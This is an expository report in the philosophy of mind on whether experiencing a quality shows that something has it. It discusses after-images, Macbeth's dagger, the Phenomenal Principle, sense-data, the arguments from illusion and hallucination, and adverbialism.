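# Does experiencing something show that it exists? Qualia and scientific naturalism

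## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way turquoise looks to someone or the way a toothache hurts. Philosophers disagree about what qualia are, and some deny that there are any. Much of the disagreement concerns the inference that if something looks green, greenness must be present, if not in the world then in the mind. Scientific naturalism is the view that everything that exists is either described by the natural sciences or made up of things they describe. The inference is hard to reconcile with this view because it is unclear where such a quality would fit in a brain as science describes it.

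### A green after-image

A person stares at a red patch for half a minute, turns to a white wall and reports a green patch there. This is an after-image, and its causes are fairly well understood. The eye has three types of cone, light-sensitive cells that respond best to long, medium or short wavelengths, and strong light makes a cone less sensitive. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, modelled the effect by applying the formula (G − P) / P to each type of cone separately, where P is how strongly the coloured patch excites that type and G is how strongly the colourless background does. Suppose a patch excites the medium-wave cones half as much as the background does, and the long-wave cones a quarter more. The formula gives +1 for the medium-wave cones and −0.2 for the long-wave ones, so the colourless area looks greenish.

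The colour of the after-image depends on the shade of the patch more than philosophers' examples suggest. When 31 observers in Witzel's first experiment matched their after-images to samples, they matched the after-image of a saturated red to a hue that people call blue. Purple and magenta produced green after-images. Zeki, Cheadle and colleagues (2017), in *The Constancy of Colored After-Images*, had six people look at a magenta patch for 30 seconds and then at a white board, and all six reported green. The red patch in the philosophical example is therefore best imagined as purplish. Zeki and colleagues place the origin of the after-image's colour in the visual brain, while Witzel places it in the cones, but no part of the wall turns green on either account.

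The case raises three questions, which are easy to run together:

- Is there a green object?
- Is greenness instantiated anywhere on this occasion, that is, does anything have it?
- Does the experience exist, and does it have a felt quality of its own?

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), the British psychologist and philosopher U. T. Place observed that no green object in the person's surroundings fits the report, and that nothing in the brain is green either. An inner object that was literally green would have no place in physics. Some philosophers have nevertheless believed in such objects, which they call sense-data. A sense-datum is an object, usually a mental one, that really has the qualities that appear in experience.

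Even if no object is green, greenness might belong to something that nobody would ordinarily call an object, such as a state of the person. William Lycan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness*, uses "quale" in a strict sense for a qualitative property inhering in a sensory state, such as the colour of an after-image. Someone who thinks there are such qualia can agree with Place about the wall and still hold that something has the greenness.

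The person plainly has an experience. The dispute is over whether it has a felt quality of its own, beyond being an experience of something green.

### Macbeth's dagger

Hallucination separates the questions more clearly. In the second act of the Folger Shakespeare Library's *Macbeth*, Macbeth is on his way to murder King Duncan when a dagger appears before him, its handle toward his hand. He reaches for it and grasps nothing, yet it still looks as solid as the real dagger he then draws. Drops of blood appear on the hallucinated blade. Macbeth rightly concludes of this dagger, "There's no such thing."

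His conclusion leaves open whether anything is red. There may be a mental image with real red spots on it, or there may be nothing red and it only seems to Macbeth that there is. His conclusion also doesn't rule out the experience, which is a specific one. D'Ambrosio (2020) remarks in *An Empirical Solution to the Puzzle of Macbeth's Dagger* that Macbeth is having a visual experience of a dagger and not of an artillery rifle. A philosopher can deny the dagger and the redness and still think that the experience has a felt quality. Illusionists deny the felt quality too, since they hold that experiences only seem to have felt qualities, but they accept that the experience exists.

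The verb "see" causes part of the trouble. If seeing is a relation to a thing, as touching is, then Macbeth only seems to see a dagger. Reinhardt Grossmann holds instead, in *The Fourth Way*, that an act of seeing can occur although its object does not exist, and that everyone knows Macbeth could have seen a dagger when there was none. He cites A. J. Ayer's diagnosis that people introduce sense-data only when they decide both to say that the hallucinator sees something and to rule that whatever anyone sees must exist. In D'Ambrosio's seven experiments on such verbs, English speakers treated "see" much like "touch", which requires an object that exists, and "perceive" much more like "search for", which does not. These results are good evidence about English, but they cannot show whether anything red was present to Macbeth, and his experience took place on either usage.

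### Experience, phenomenal character and qualia

An experience is a conscious episode such as seeing, hearing or being in pain. The word has to stay neutral about what such an episode consists in, because otherwise the definition would settle the question. Keith Frankish, the philosopher who named illusionism, uses the word in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) for the mental states that sensory systems directly produce. The claim that experiences have felt qualities then goes beyond the definition, so someone can deny it without denying that people see green or feel pain. Other writers include the felt quality in the definition of "experience" or "consciousness", and some disputes arise only because writers define these words differently.

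The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like to have it. Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, asks the reader to imagine looking at a bright turquoise paint sample and then at a dull brown one. The two experiences differ greatly in what it is like to have them, and this is a difference in phenomenal character.

In the broad sense, "qualia" means phenomenal character, whatever its nature. That character could be physical, for example, or consist in the way an experience represents the world. In the narrow sense, qualia are intrinsic felt qualities of experience that represent nothing. A quality is intrinsic if a thing has it regardless of its relations to other things. Tye illustrates the narrow sense with a painting of a dalmatian. A viewer can attend to the dog in the picture or to the blobs of paint, which have colours and shapes of their own.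 Narrow qualia would be to an experience what the paint is to the picture. People who believe in narrow qualia usually add that these qualities could vary while everything the experience represents stayed the same. Two people might then both see a lime as green but differ in how seeing it feels.

When the American philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote about qualia in 1929, he meant properties of sense-data. Sense-data later fell out of favour, and by the second half of the twentieth century, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers had largely stopped tying the word to them and used it for phenomenal character in general. The older and stricter uses survived. Daniel Dennett, the best-known critic of qualia, uses an even stricter sense, in which qualia are also non-physical, impossible to put into words and impossible for the person who has them to be wrong about.

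So "there are no qualia" can mean very different things. *Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak, 2018) quotes a 2002 passage in which Tye, without contradiction, finds it very difficult to deny qualia in the broad sense and calls the narrow kind "a philosophical myth". Frankish goes further than Tye and denies that experiences have any "what-it's-like" properties, physical or non-physical. He therefore denies qualia in the broad sense too, and this denial needs a different defence.

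### A property and the things that have it

Saying that a property exists is different from saying that something has it. People can understand the description "a human twenty metres tall", for example, but nobody fits it. Philosophers call a property uninstantiated when nothing has it. Metaphysicians have long disputed whether such properties still exist as abstract items, but the argument about qualia does not depend on the answer.

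Frankish explains in a footnote that when he denies that phenomenal properties exist, he means that "they are not instantiated in our world". Illusionists need not deny that they exist merely as properties. Shabasson, another illusionist, says more bluntly that phenomenal greenness does not exist and that people wrongly judge that something has it. The two may differ over abstract properties, but they agree that nothing in anyone's experience is phenomenally green, a claim their opponents reject.

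"Phenomenal greenness" is the supposed felt quality of an experience of green, not the colour of leaves. A leaf could be green even if nobody had ever felt anything, and someone who believes that an experience of a leaf has phenomenal greenness need not think that the experience is the same colour as the leaf. Whether anything is green when the after-image appears is therefore a separate question from whether the experience is phenomenally green.

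People can think about a property that nothing has. In the exchange *Phenomenal Consciousness*, Frankish compares phenomenal properties with ghosts, which are real only in the sense that people have beliefs about them. Both are intentional objects, which are what mental states are about, whether or not they exist, as when someone searches for the fountain of youth. A twenty-metre human is easy to think of because the idea combines humans and metres, which are both real, and the idea of a ghost combines familiar elements in much the same way. But phenomenal greenness is supposed to be simple, so the idea of it can't be assembled from parts. In *Dis-Illusioning Experiences*, William Robinson (2023) asks how a mind could come to represent phenomenal greenness if nothing had ever had it, and finds that several leading illusionists, including Frankish, have not answered this question.

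Denying that anything has a property also differs from wanting people to stop talking about it. Irvine and Sprevak's example is the physicist Ernst Mach, who did not believe in atoms but thought physicists should keep using the concept because it helped them make predictions. Someone could likewise deny phenomenal properties but want psychologists to keep the vocabulary of feels, or believe in phenomenal properties but want scientists to stop using that vocabulary.

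### Scientific naturalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Naturalism* (2007), David Papineau warns that "naturalism" has no very precise meaning and that few philosophers like to call themselves non-naturalists. Two claims with more definite meanings matter most for qualia.

One naturalist claim is that people should believe in what the best available science needs. The American philosopher W. V. Quine supplied a test for what a theory needs in *On What There Is* (1948). We restate the theory so that its claims take the form "there is an x such that ...". The theory is then committed to whatever has to be among the values of x for those claims to be true. PhilPapers' *Quantification and Ontology* gives the slogan "to be is to be the value of a variable". Restating can remove an apparent commitment. For example, "The average family has 1.8 children" can be rewritten as a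 division of the number of children by the number of families, which removes the apparent commitment to a family with 1.8 children. The test shows only what a person accepts in accepting a theory, and the naturalist adds that the theory to accept is the best science.

This puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes in qualia. Witzel's model of after-images has terms for cones, light and the colours that observers chose as matches, but none for a felt quality. Despite the model's success, a believer in qualia can say that the observers were matching the look of the after-image, and that the experiment makes no sense unless there was such a look. The sceptic will say that the choices are the data, and that a theory that explains them leaves nothing else to explain. The two sides still disagree about whether an account of people's judgements about their experience has to mention qualia.

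Frankish thinks that experiencing something does not show that it exists, and has written that "science finds nothing qualitative in our brains". Bernardo Kastrup, who rejects physicalism (the view that everything is physical), objects that Frankish is passing off a metaphysical view as a scientific result. In *The sincere art of obfuscation*, Kastrup (2019) argues that science describes nature in measurable quantities, but that it does not follow that nature contains no qualities. This is logically correct and undercuts the claim that science has disproved qualia, but it gives the naturalist no reason to believe in them.

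The naturalist's other claim is the causal closure of the physical, which holds that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. This needs qualifying because, as Barbara Montero points out in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, the big bang may have had no cause. The usual remedy is to restrict the principle to events that have one. Quantum events may also lack a sufficient cause, and Papineau says that for them closure means that earlier physical conditions fix the chances. The principle is not trivial, since most subjects are not closed in this way. *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* gives the example of biology, where a non-biological cause, a meteorite, helped to kill the dinosaurs. Scientists have not always accepted closure either, and early Newtonians readily posited mental forces alongside gravity. Papineau credits its acceptance partly to twentieth-century work on nerve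 cells, which found no effect that needed a force unknown outside living bodies.

Closure bears on qualia through an argument that Papineau has done much to develop. Applied to the after-image, it runs as follows:

1. The person's experience helps to cause the words "I see green", and speaking is a physical event.
2. By closure, that event has a sufficient physical cause, in nerves and muscles.
3. Such events do not regularly have two independent sufficient causes, as a death would if two bullets struck the victim at the same instant.
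4. So the experience is not something separate from the physical cause.

Suppose the felt greenness is non-physical. If it helped to produce the words, either closure is false or the words had a redundant cause. If it did not, the person would have said the same thing without it, and philosophers would have written the same books defending qualia. Closure allows for qualia that have no effects, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "nomological danglers" because they hang from the laws of nature and explain no behaviour. But Quine's test counts against them, because a science that aims to explain what people do and say does not need something that makes no difference to either. Physical qualia avoid both objections, which is why so many naturalists have tried to show that qualia are physical.

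Some philosophers doubt the argument's premises. E. J. Lowe, in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, argues that some forms of dualism, on which the mind is more than the physical, are consistent with the strongest plausible closure principles. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* discusses the view that fundamental physics contains no causation, which would make it hard to find evidence there for a principle about causes. These doubts weaken the case against non-physical qualia, but they do not make the case for them, which most people base on how things appear.

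The report therefore begins with the inference from appearance to existence, applied first to daggers and after-images and then to colours. It then covers attempts to explain qualia as physical, arguments that there are no qualia, and objections to those arguments. It ends with the question of how much of the dispute is about words.

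## The argument that an apparent quality must belong to something

When a green after-image appears on a white wall, neither the wall nor anything in the brain is green. People who conclude that something else must be green rely on a claim that the philosopher Howard Robinson named the Phenomenal Principle in 1994. His wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005), is that if there sensibly appears to someone to be a thing with a certain sensible quality, then that person is aware of something that really has that quality. Sensible qualities are those people notice through their senses, such as colours, shapes, pitches and tastes.

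With S for the person and F for the quality, the inference has this form:

- From: it appears to S that something is F.
- To: there is an x such that x is F and S is aware of x.

The Phenomenal Principle moves from "it appears to S that something is F" to "something is F". The premise reports how things appear and doesn't commit anyone to an F thing. A more cautious inference would conclude only that there is an x such that x appears F to S. When a white wall looks yellow, the cautious conclusion is true because the wall appears yellow, and it doesn't follow that anything is yellow. Applied to Macbeth's hallucination, the Phenomenal Principle implies that something is red and dagger-shaped, but not that there is a dagger, since being a weapon is not a sensible quality.

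### What "appears" has to mean

The principle is plausible only for the phenomenal use of "appears" and "looks", one of three uses that Roderick Chisholm distinguished in 1957 and Frank Jackson in 1977. In the epistemic use, the speaker reports what the evidence supports. If the shutters next door are closed, it may look as if the neighbours have gone away, but nobody would infer that someone must really have gone away. In the comparative use, a wall looks yellow if it looks the way yellow things look in daylight. This leaves open what that way of looking is and whether anything yellow is present. In the phenomenal use, which Chisholm called non-comparative, the speaker describes the look itself, typically in words for colour, shape or distance.

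Robinson's word "sensibly" restricts the principle to the phenomenal use. One reason to separate this use from the comparative one is that "yellow things look yellow in daylight" seems informative, but on the comparative reading it would mean only that yellow things look the way yellow things look. In *Scientific Thought* (1923), the British philosopher C. D. Broad gave a reason to separate the phenomenal use from judgement too. Someone who is quite sure that a penny is round would not judge it to be elliptical, but it still looks elliptical to them when seen from the side.

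### Price's tomato and Broad's penny

H. H. Price, writing in 1932, thought the principle needed no argument. The Grice Club (2020), a philosophy blog, reproduces the passage in which he looks at a tomato. He can doubt whether it is a tomato or painted wax, and even whether any material thing is there, but not that a round, somewhat bulgy red patch exists. He likewise held that when a table appears brown to him, he is acquainted with "an actual instance of brownness".

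Price's test of doubt shows only that someone who doubts that any material thing is there can still be certain that it looks as if something red and bulgy is there. He thought it also showed that a red patch exists, but that is the point in dispute. A person can deny that the patch exists without overlooking how things look.

Broad argued that something has to explain why the penny looks elliptical and not, say, square, and he found this "very hard to understand" if nothing elliptical is before the mind. The laws of perspective predict which shape the penny will seem to have from which position. Broad thought them beside the point, because he wanted to know how a round penny that keeps its shape can present a series of different ellipses. He concluded that the viewer is aware of a series of elliptical objects, which he called sensa. He made the same case for a straight stick that looks bent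 in water. People easily credit Julius Caesar or the North Pole with properties they lack, since nobody now observes Caesar and few people have been to the Pole. But the stick is in plain view, and Broad could not see how it could look bent if nothing bent was present.

Broad immediately added that he did not consider the argument conclusive. On a rival view, the multiple relation theory, looking elliptical is a basic relation between the penny, a mind and the characteristic of being elliptical, and nothing elliptical needs to be there. Broad thought this theory could perhaps explain the same facts, and he set it aside only to work out his own. His case for the principle is therefore an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Philosophers have proposed several more of these since 1923.

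### The white wall that looks yellow

The principle does its best-known work in the argument from illusion. An illusion, in this debate, is an experience in which someone perceives a real object that looks other than it is. The philosopher A. D. Smith's example is a white wall that looks yellow in peculiar lighting:

1. The wall looks yellow to S, but it is white.
2. By the Phenomenal Principle, S is directly aware of something yellow.
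3. The wall is not yellow, so the yellow thing is not the wall.
4. So S is not directly aware of the wall.
5. Seeing the wall in this light is so like seeing it in ordinary light that the same account must apply to both.
6. So S is not directly aware of the wall in ordinary light either, when it looks white.
7. If people are not directly aware of ordinary objects even when these look as they are, they never are.

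"Directly" means without first being aware of something else. Television viewers, for example, are aware of a footballer only indirectly, through a picture. The claim that the yellow thing is not the wall applies Leibniz's law, the principle that if one thing has a quality that another lacks, they are two different things. The argument holds that one account must cover both kinds of light because the lamp could change from white to yellow by imperceptible degrees, and at no stage would it be plausible that S had stopped being directly aware of the wall and become directly aware of something else.

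So far the argument shows only what people are not aware of. To conclude that they are aware of a mental object, its defenders have to rule out physical candidates for the yellow thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* considers whether it could be something on the cornea or floating inside the eyeball, and reports that investigators have found nothing there that matches what people experience. The defenders conclude that the yellow thing is a mental object, which they call a sense-datum. Sense-datum theorists then explain all appearances in the same way. On their view, something looks yellow to S when S is directly aware of a yellow sense-datum, whether S is seeing a lemon, misperceiving a wall or hallucinating. Most add that S does perceive the lemon, but indirectly, through the sense-data it causes.

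"Sense-datum" can also mean much less than this. G. E. Moore asked his readers to look at their right hand and pick out the thing they would naturally take to be part of its surface, though they might doubt this on reflection. He called that thing a sense-datum, whatever it turned out to be. Barnes (1945), in *The Myth of Sense-Data*, pointed out that on this definition everyone who thinks hands have visible surfaces believes in sense-data. The disputed theory adds that sense-data are private to one person and distinct from physical objects, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data* lists as the usual additions. The Phenomenal Principle by itself implies only that there is a yellow object, so each addition needs its own argument.

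### Whether the yellow thing hides the wall

French and Walters (2018), in *The Invalidity of the Argument from Illusion*, observe that even if the principle is true and S is aware of something yellow that is not the wall, it doesn't follow that S is unaware of the wall. S might be directly aware of both, just as people who look out over a field are aware of the grass, the sky and the birds at once. Gu (2020), in *The Argument from Illusion and the Uniqueness Assumption*, credits Paul Snowdon with having seen this gap in the argument in 1992.

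One way to close this gap is to add the converse of the Phenomenal Principle, that whenever S is directly aware of something F, something appears F to S. Since nothing looks white to S, S could not be directly aware of the white wall. But the converse also has the odd result that someone who sees a square board half hidden behind a bush is not directly aware of the board if nothing looks square to them.

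The other repair is to add the premise that if S, in an illusion, is directly aware of a sense-datum distinct from the ordinary object, then S is not directly aware of that object. French and Walters call this the Exclusion Assumption. It makes the reasoning about the wall valid, but it is far from obvious. Smith's defence of it, the best known, uses a tomato that looks black in certain light. He argues that the shape S sees is the shape of something black, and the tomato isn't black, so the shape can't be the tomato's either. If the colour belongs to a sense-datum, so does every other visible feature, and S is not directly aware of the tomato.

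French and Walters reply with the example of a white wall behind yellow film. We see the film and see the wall through it. Someone may object that the yellow thing in the original case looks opaque, and nobody can see a wall through an opaque thing. But the film and wall together also look yellow and opaque, and they form a composite that includes the wall. Gu accepts that S may see a composite but doubts this model of it, because transparency is a matter of letting light through, so neither "transparent" nor "opaque" properly applies to an immaterial object. Gu prefers the example of a round table under a green cloth. The cloth hides the table's colour but has the shape of the tabletop, and a guest counting the tables in the room will include that one.

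This leaves the sense-datum theorist with an unsupported premise, although it does not prove that S sees the wall. It also limits where sense-data are needed. When the white wall looks white, the wall itself is a white thing of which S can be aware, so the Phenomenal Principle is satisfied without any mental object. The gap makes no difference to the after-image, because the argument uses the principle to introduce a coloured object before the invalid step. No one thinks that the green patch is a wall that merely looks green, so whether anything is green in this case depends on the principle alone.

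### The argument from hallucination

Other philosophers begin with hallucination and do without the principle. Imagine someone looking at a snow-covered churchyard, and then imagine an experience which that person could not tell apart from this one, although no churchyard was there. Real hallucinations, Macbeth's included, are seldom so good. The argument requires only that a perfect one is possible:

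1. In a hallucination, S is not directly aware of an ordinary object.
2. The same account must apply to seeing as to a hallucination that S could not tell apart from it.
3. So S is never directly aware of an ordinary object.

In the argument from illusion, the corresponding claim about the wall needed the Phenomenal Principle, Leibniz's law and a further assumption. Here the opening premise follows from what philosophers mean by "hallucination". The weight falls on the claim that both experiences need the same account. Crane (2005), in *What is the problem of perception?*, considers this the deeper of the two problems and traces it to a conflict among four assumptions:

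- The only objects that people perceive are ordinary ones, which do not depend on the mind.
- What an experience is like depends partly on the object perceived, so that the experience of the churchyard would be different if the snow were grey and melting.
- Perfect hallucinations are possible.
- Experiences that the subject cannot tell apart are of the same specific psychological kind.

The other claims are consistent without the claim about kinds. Seeing the churchyard would then involve the churchyard, and hallucinating a churchyard would only be indistinguishable from seeing one. The claim about kinds rules this out, because an experience that partly depends on its object cannot be of the same specific kind as one that has no object.

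Even if the argument from hallucination succeeds, it does not show that anything is white when S hallucinates snow. To show that, it needs a premise about what hallucinators are aware of, like the one in the version Stoljar (2009) sets out in *Perception*. In this version, a feverish patient hallucinates a yellow banana on a desk. The argument is that the patient perceives something, and since nothing physical fits, it is something mental. Because the case is indistinguishable from ordinary seeing, people who see real bananas perceive something mental too. Both conclusions about mental things depend on the premise that the patient perceives something, which someone who sides with Macbeth will deny.

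Even if that premise is true, it doesn't establish the Phenomenal Principle. In *A Theory of Sense-Data*, Lee (2024) assumes that anyone who has a perceptual experience is presented with some concrete particular, but notes that this leaves open which qualities the particular has. Someone who hallucinates a yellow banana could be presented with an object that isn't yellow. A believer in green sense-data therefore has to defend both the claim that experience always has an existing object and the separate claim that the object has the quality that appears.

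### Fallacy or fact about experience

Barnes thought that sense-datum theorists had reasoned badly. If a red rose appears pink to me, it does not follow that the rose or anything else is pink. Place's "phenomenological fallacy" is a later version of this charge. Barnes also anticipated the objection that a person who sees pink cannot doubt that something pink is there. He replied that "this appears pink" is safe because it states the evidence without drawing a conclusion from it.

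Anscombe traced the mistake to grammar in a 1965 essay, which she reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981). If someone bit something, there was something to bite, but "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" is true although there was no Zeus. Saying that they worshipped their idea of Zeus is a poor solution, since nobody prays to an idea. Objects of worship and thought can also be indefinite. A person can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but cannot hit a man who has no particular height. Anscombe held that verbs of sensation behave like "worship" in these respects. The philosopher Clare Mac Cumhaill explains that, on Anscombe's view, both the philosophers who say that people see sense-data and those who say that they see ordinary objects have missed this.

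D'Ambrosio's experiments only partly support her, because the English speakers in them treated "perceive" this way but not "see". Defenders of the Phenomenal Principle can give a better reply by conceding that nothing in the meaning of "appears" guarantees a pink object. In their view, the principle is true because of what perceptual experience is like, and was never meant to follow from grammar or logical form. Thinking that a rose is pink is very different from having a rose look pink, and the difference seems to be that pinkness is present when the rose looks pink.

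This reply answers the charge of fallacy, but if the principle is not a rule of logic, experience has to support it. When people attend to the experience, they find that pinkness seems to be present, and the sense-datum theorist's opponents agree that it does. Concluding from this that pinkness is present requires an inference very like the one in question. The theorist can answer that awareness of one's own experience is not another appearance that might mislead, but this is a substantial claim about self-knowledge, and Price's tomato example does not establish it.

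### The speckled hen

A hen glimpsed in a farmyard appears to have many speckles, but there is no specific number it appears to have. According to the sense-datum theory, the viewer is aware of a speckled object that has the qualities that appear. This raises the question of how many speckles that object has.

If there is no answer, sense-data are strange objects. Barnes discusses the small letters at the bottom of an optician's chart, which look as if they could be M or N, and a distant shape that might be a circle or a polygon. The shape looks neither circular nor non-circular. Barnes argues that if a sense-datum is just as it appears, then it is neither, which violates the law of excluded middle, according to which everything either has a given property or lacks it.

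Suppose instead that the sense-datum has exactly forty-eight speckles. Then it has a property that it does not appear to have. Broad accepted this, holding that a sensum is *at least* all that it appears to be and may contain unnoticed detail. But he could not allow a sensum to appear to have a quality it lacked, because he had introduced sensa to explain how a round penny can look elliptical. If a round sensum could also look elliptical, he would need further objects to explain that.

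Broad's answer is consistent with the Phenomenal Principle, which requires that something has the quality that appears but allows it to have others. Barnes's argument about the distant shape depends on the stronger claim that a sense-datum has *only* the properties it appears to have. In another of Barnes's examples, he is waiting for a number 3 bus and sees a white 3 on a black background, then looks harder and sees that it is an 8. Part of what looked black now looks white, which conflicts with the first appearance rather than adding detail to it. So either the sense-datum at first appeared to have a colour it lacked, or it changed, or a new one replaced it. The theorist can always say that it was replaced. Barnes complains that only convenience decides the matter, just as nothing decides whether someone who blinks while looking at a red patch has seen one sense-datum or two.

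The example of the hen makes the theory less attractive but does not refute it. Price wanted objects whose nature the viewer could not doubt, but a viewer can be ignorant about an object with an unnoticed forty-eighth speckle. Anscombe's approach avoids this difficulty because it allows that someone can see leaves on a branch without seeing any particular number of leaves, much as a story can mention a speckled hen without settling how many speckles it has.

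### Sense-data and the physical world

The worst problem for a scientific naturalist is explaining what a sense-datum could be. If it is yellow in the way a wall can be, it can't be anything in the brain, and a non-physical sense-datum faces the same objection from causal closure as non-physical qualia.

Sense-data are also hard to locate in space. One sense-datum is supposed to lie to the left of another, and to be round or square. Bertrand Russell gave each perceiver a private space whose arrangement roughly corresponds to that of physical space, but it is unclear how something outside physical space could have a left side or a shape. It is also unclear how an experience could bring such an object into existence, or what physical law would govern this. Moore at first avoided this question by holding that sense-data exist independently of the mind, which made them even harder to fit into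 nature.

Some philosophers accept that sense-data conflict with naturalism. Howard Robinson and John Foster both held that sense-data exist and that naturalism is therefore false, and Robinson's *Perception and Idealism* (2022) still defends the sense-datum theory. Their position is consistent. An argument from naturalism will not persuade people who think the evidence for sense-data is better than the evidence for naturalism, but to reject naturalism on this basis they must rely heavily on the Phenomenal Principle or on the premise that hallucinators are aware of something.

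Lee tries to keep both sense-data and a physical mind. On this theory, sense-data are neural states as they appear to the person who has them, so the theory adds no non-physical objects to the world. Nothing in the brain has to be yellow either, because the qualities of sense-data differ in kind from the colours of walls and lemons. But the original principle was interesting partly because it implied that when something looks yellow, something has that very quality. Lee gives this up, because the quality that the sense-datum has is not the yellow of lemons.

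Lee admits that hardly anyone now accepts sense-data, which were among the least popular options in a 2020 survey of philosophers. Stoljar reports a consensus that the theory is false but no agreement about where the argument for it goes wrong. Adverbialists say that the hallucinator senses in a certain way without being aware of any object. Intentionalists say that the experience represents a yellow thing that need not exist. Naive realists deny that seeing and hallucinating need the same account.

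## Three theories on which the apparent thing need not exist

Adverbialists, intentionalists and naive realists usually deny that someone who hallucinates is aware of something that exists. They can agree that there appears to be a green patch on the wall even though no green patch exists, either there or in the mind. They disagree about what the experience consists of, and in particular about whether it has a felt quality that represents nothing.

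### Seeking, kicking and experiencing

A person can seek something that doesn't exist, but can't kick a stone that doesn't exist. According to legend, the Spanish explorer Ponce de León sought the Fountain of Youth, which did not exist. He wasn't looking for something in his own mind because, as Harman (1990) observes in *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*, he already had the idea of the fountain and wanted the real thing.

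D'Ambrosio (2019), in *A New Perceptual Adverbialism*, lists three marks of verbs like "seek", any one of which sets a verb apart from "kick":

- The object need not exist, as with the fountain.
- There need be no particular object. John can seek a business partner without seeking anyone in particular.
- Swapping one description of a thing for another can turn a truth into a falsehood. If Ortcutt is the shortest spy and John doesn't know it, John can seek Ortcutt without seeking the shortest spy. But anyone who kicks Ortcutt kicks the shortest spy.

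Sentences with such verbs are often ambiguous. "John seeks a business partner" may mean that there is a certain person he is after, or only that he wants to find some partner or other. Logicians mark the difference by where they put the quantifier, the phrase "there is an x such that". With appearances, it can go in two places:

- Outside: there is an x such that it appears to S that x is green.
- Inside: it appears to S that there is an x such that x is green.

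Both sentences are true when a white wall looks green to S. When S hallucinates a green leaf, the inside sentence is true, but the truth of the outside sentence is disputed. Getting from the inside sentence to the green object of the Phenomenal Principle takes two steps. Moving the quantifier out gives S an object, and dropping "it appears" makes that object green.

Whether the quantifier can move out depends on whether "experiences" works like "kicks" or like "seeks". Anscombe thought that people use some verbs both ways. In her example, a man aims at what he takes to be a stag but is in fact his father. A witness who says that he aimed at his father is right in one sense, though the man was not trying to hit his father. D'Ambrosio's experiments gave different results for "see" and "perceive". Crane avoids the dispute by stipulating that "has an experience as of" does not require an existing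 object, while granting that "perceives" may. *Perceptual consciousness and intensional transitive verbs* (D'Ambrosio and Stoljar 2023) argues that "conscious of" also works like "seeks". People are inclined to say that a conscious person is always conscious of something, and also that a hallucinator is conscious of nothing. These claims conflict only if being conscious of something requires that thing to exist.

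These points about verbs do not answer the sense-datum theorist's appeal to what experience is like, so an opponent still has to explain the experience without positing a green object.

### Meinong and Quine on objects that do not exist

A search for the Fountain of Youth differs from a search for El Dorado, although neither place exists. The searches seem to have different objects, which raises the question of what these objects are. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong thought that some objects don't exist but still have properties. The golden mountain, for example, is golden. On this view, the after-image could be a green patch that does not exist. The Phenomenal Principle would then be true in a way, since S would be aware of a green thing, but nobody would have to locate that thing in the brain.

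Stoljar discusses a related view on which a hallucinated banana "subsists" but does not exist. This would block the argument for sense-data, which takes the banana to be mental because no existing physical thing matches it. Stoljar objects that nobody has a clear idea of how subsisting differs from existing.

Quine ridiculed such views in *On What There Is*. He asked whether the possible fat man in an empty doorway is the same possible man as the possible bald man in that doorway, and how many possible men are standing there. If nothing settles such questions, he thought, it makes no sense to speak of objects at all. He also tried to remove the motive for believing in them. "Pegasus does not exist" seems to require a Pegasus for the sentence to be about, but we can restate it as "nothing is a winged horse that Bellerophon captured". Sentences about searches need a different restatement, and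 Quine gave one in 1956. To seek is to strive to find, so Ponce de León strove to make it true that there is a fountain of youth that he finds. Here "there is" is part of what he strove to make true, so the sentence doesn't imply that a fountain of youth exists.

Meinong's followers can reply that a non-existent object may be incomplete, so a hallucinated hen has no particular number of speckles. This answers some of Quine's questions, but his restatements leave little reason to believe in such objects. Many philosophers now use the term "intentional object" without believing in non-existent objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "object" can be used here as it is in "object of attention", which does not name a kind of thing. On this usage, saying that S's experience has a green patch as its intentional object only describes how things seem to S.

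### Adverbialism

C. J. Ducasse and Roderick Chisholm, writing in the middle of the twentieth century, defended adverbialism, which treats experiences as ways of sensing. On this view, "S has a green after-image" misleadingly suggests a relation between S and an image, and "S senses greenly" is a better description. Similarly, someone who makes a horrible error errs horribly, without bringing into existence a thing that is horrible. Written with a quantifier, "S senses greenly" means that there is an event e such that e is a sensing by S and e occurs greenly. The event exists, but it isn't green, and nothing else has to be, because "greenly" describes how S senses. S senses in the same way when seeing a leaf and when hallucinating one, but the causes differ.

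Adverbialism therefore eliminates the green object and any instance of greenness. It usually keeps the felt quality, because the property of occurring greenly is most naturally understood as a quale in the narrow sense. This can appeal to a naturalist, since brains contain events with properties, and the property of being a green-type sensing might turn out to be a neural one.

In 1975 Frank Jackson published an objection, the many-property problem, that persuaded most philosophers to abandon the theory. Suppose S has an experience of a brown square and a green triangle. The adverbialist reports that S senses brownly and squarely and greenly and triangularly. If S instead has an experience of a brown triangle and a green square, the adverbialist reports that S senses brownly and triangularly and greenly and squarely. The two reports are equivalent, because the order of items joined by "and"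 makes no difference, yet the experiences are plainly different. A sense-datum theorist can distinguish them by saying that in the first experience one object is both brown and square and another is both green and triangular, but the adverbialist has given up the objects that would pair each colour with its shape.

Michael Tye, who defended adverbialism before he became an intentionalist, used longer adverbs: S senses a-brown-square-ly and a-green-triangle-ly. This description differs from the one about the brown triangle. But anyone who has an experience of a brown square has an experience of something brown, and the hyphenated adverbs leave that inference unexplained, because "brown" is no more a logical part of "a-brown-square-ly" than "cat" is of "cattle". The adverbialist can insist that sensing a-brown-square-ly simply involves sensing brownly, and that there is nothing more to explain.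 Crane and Grzankowski, in *The Significance of the Many Property Problem*, think this may be the best reply available but find it ad hoc.

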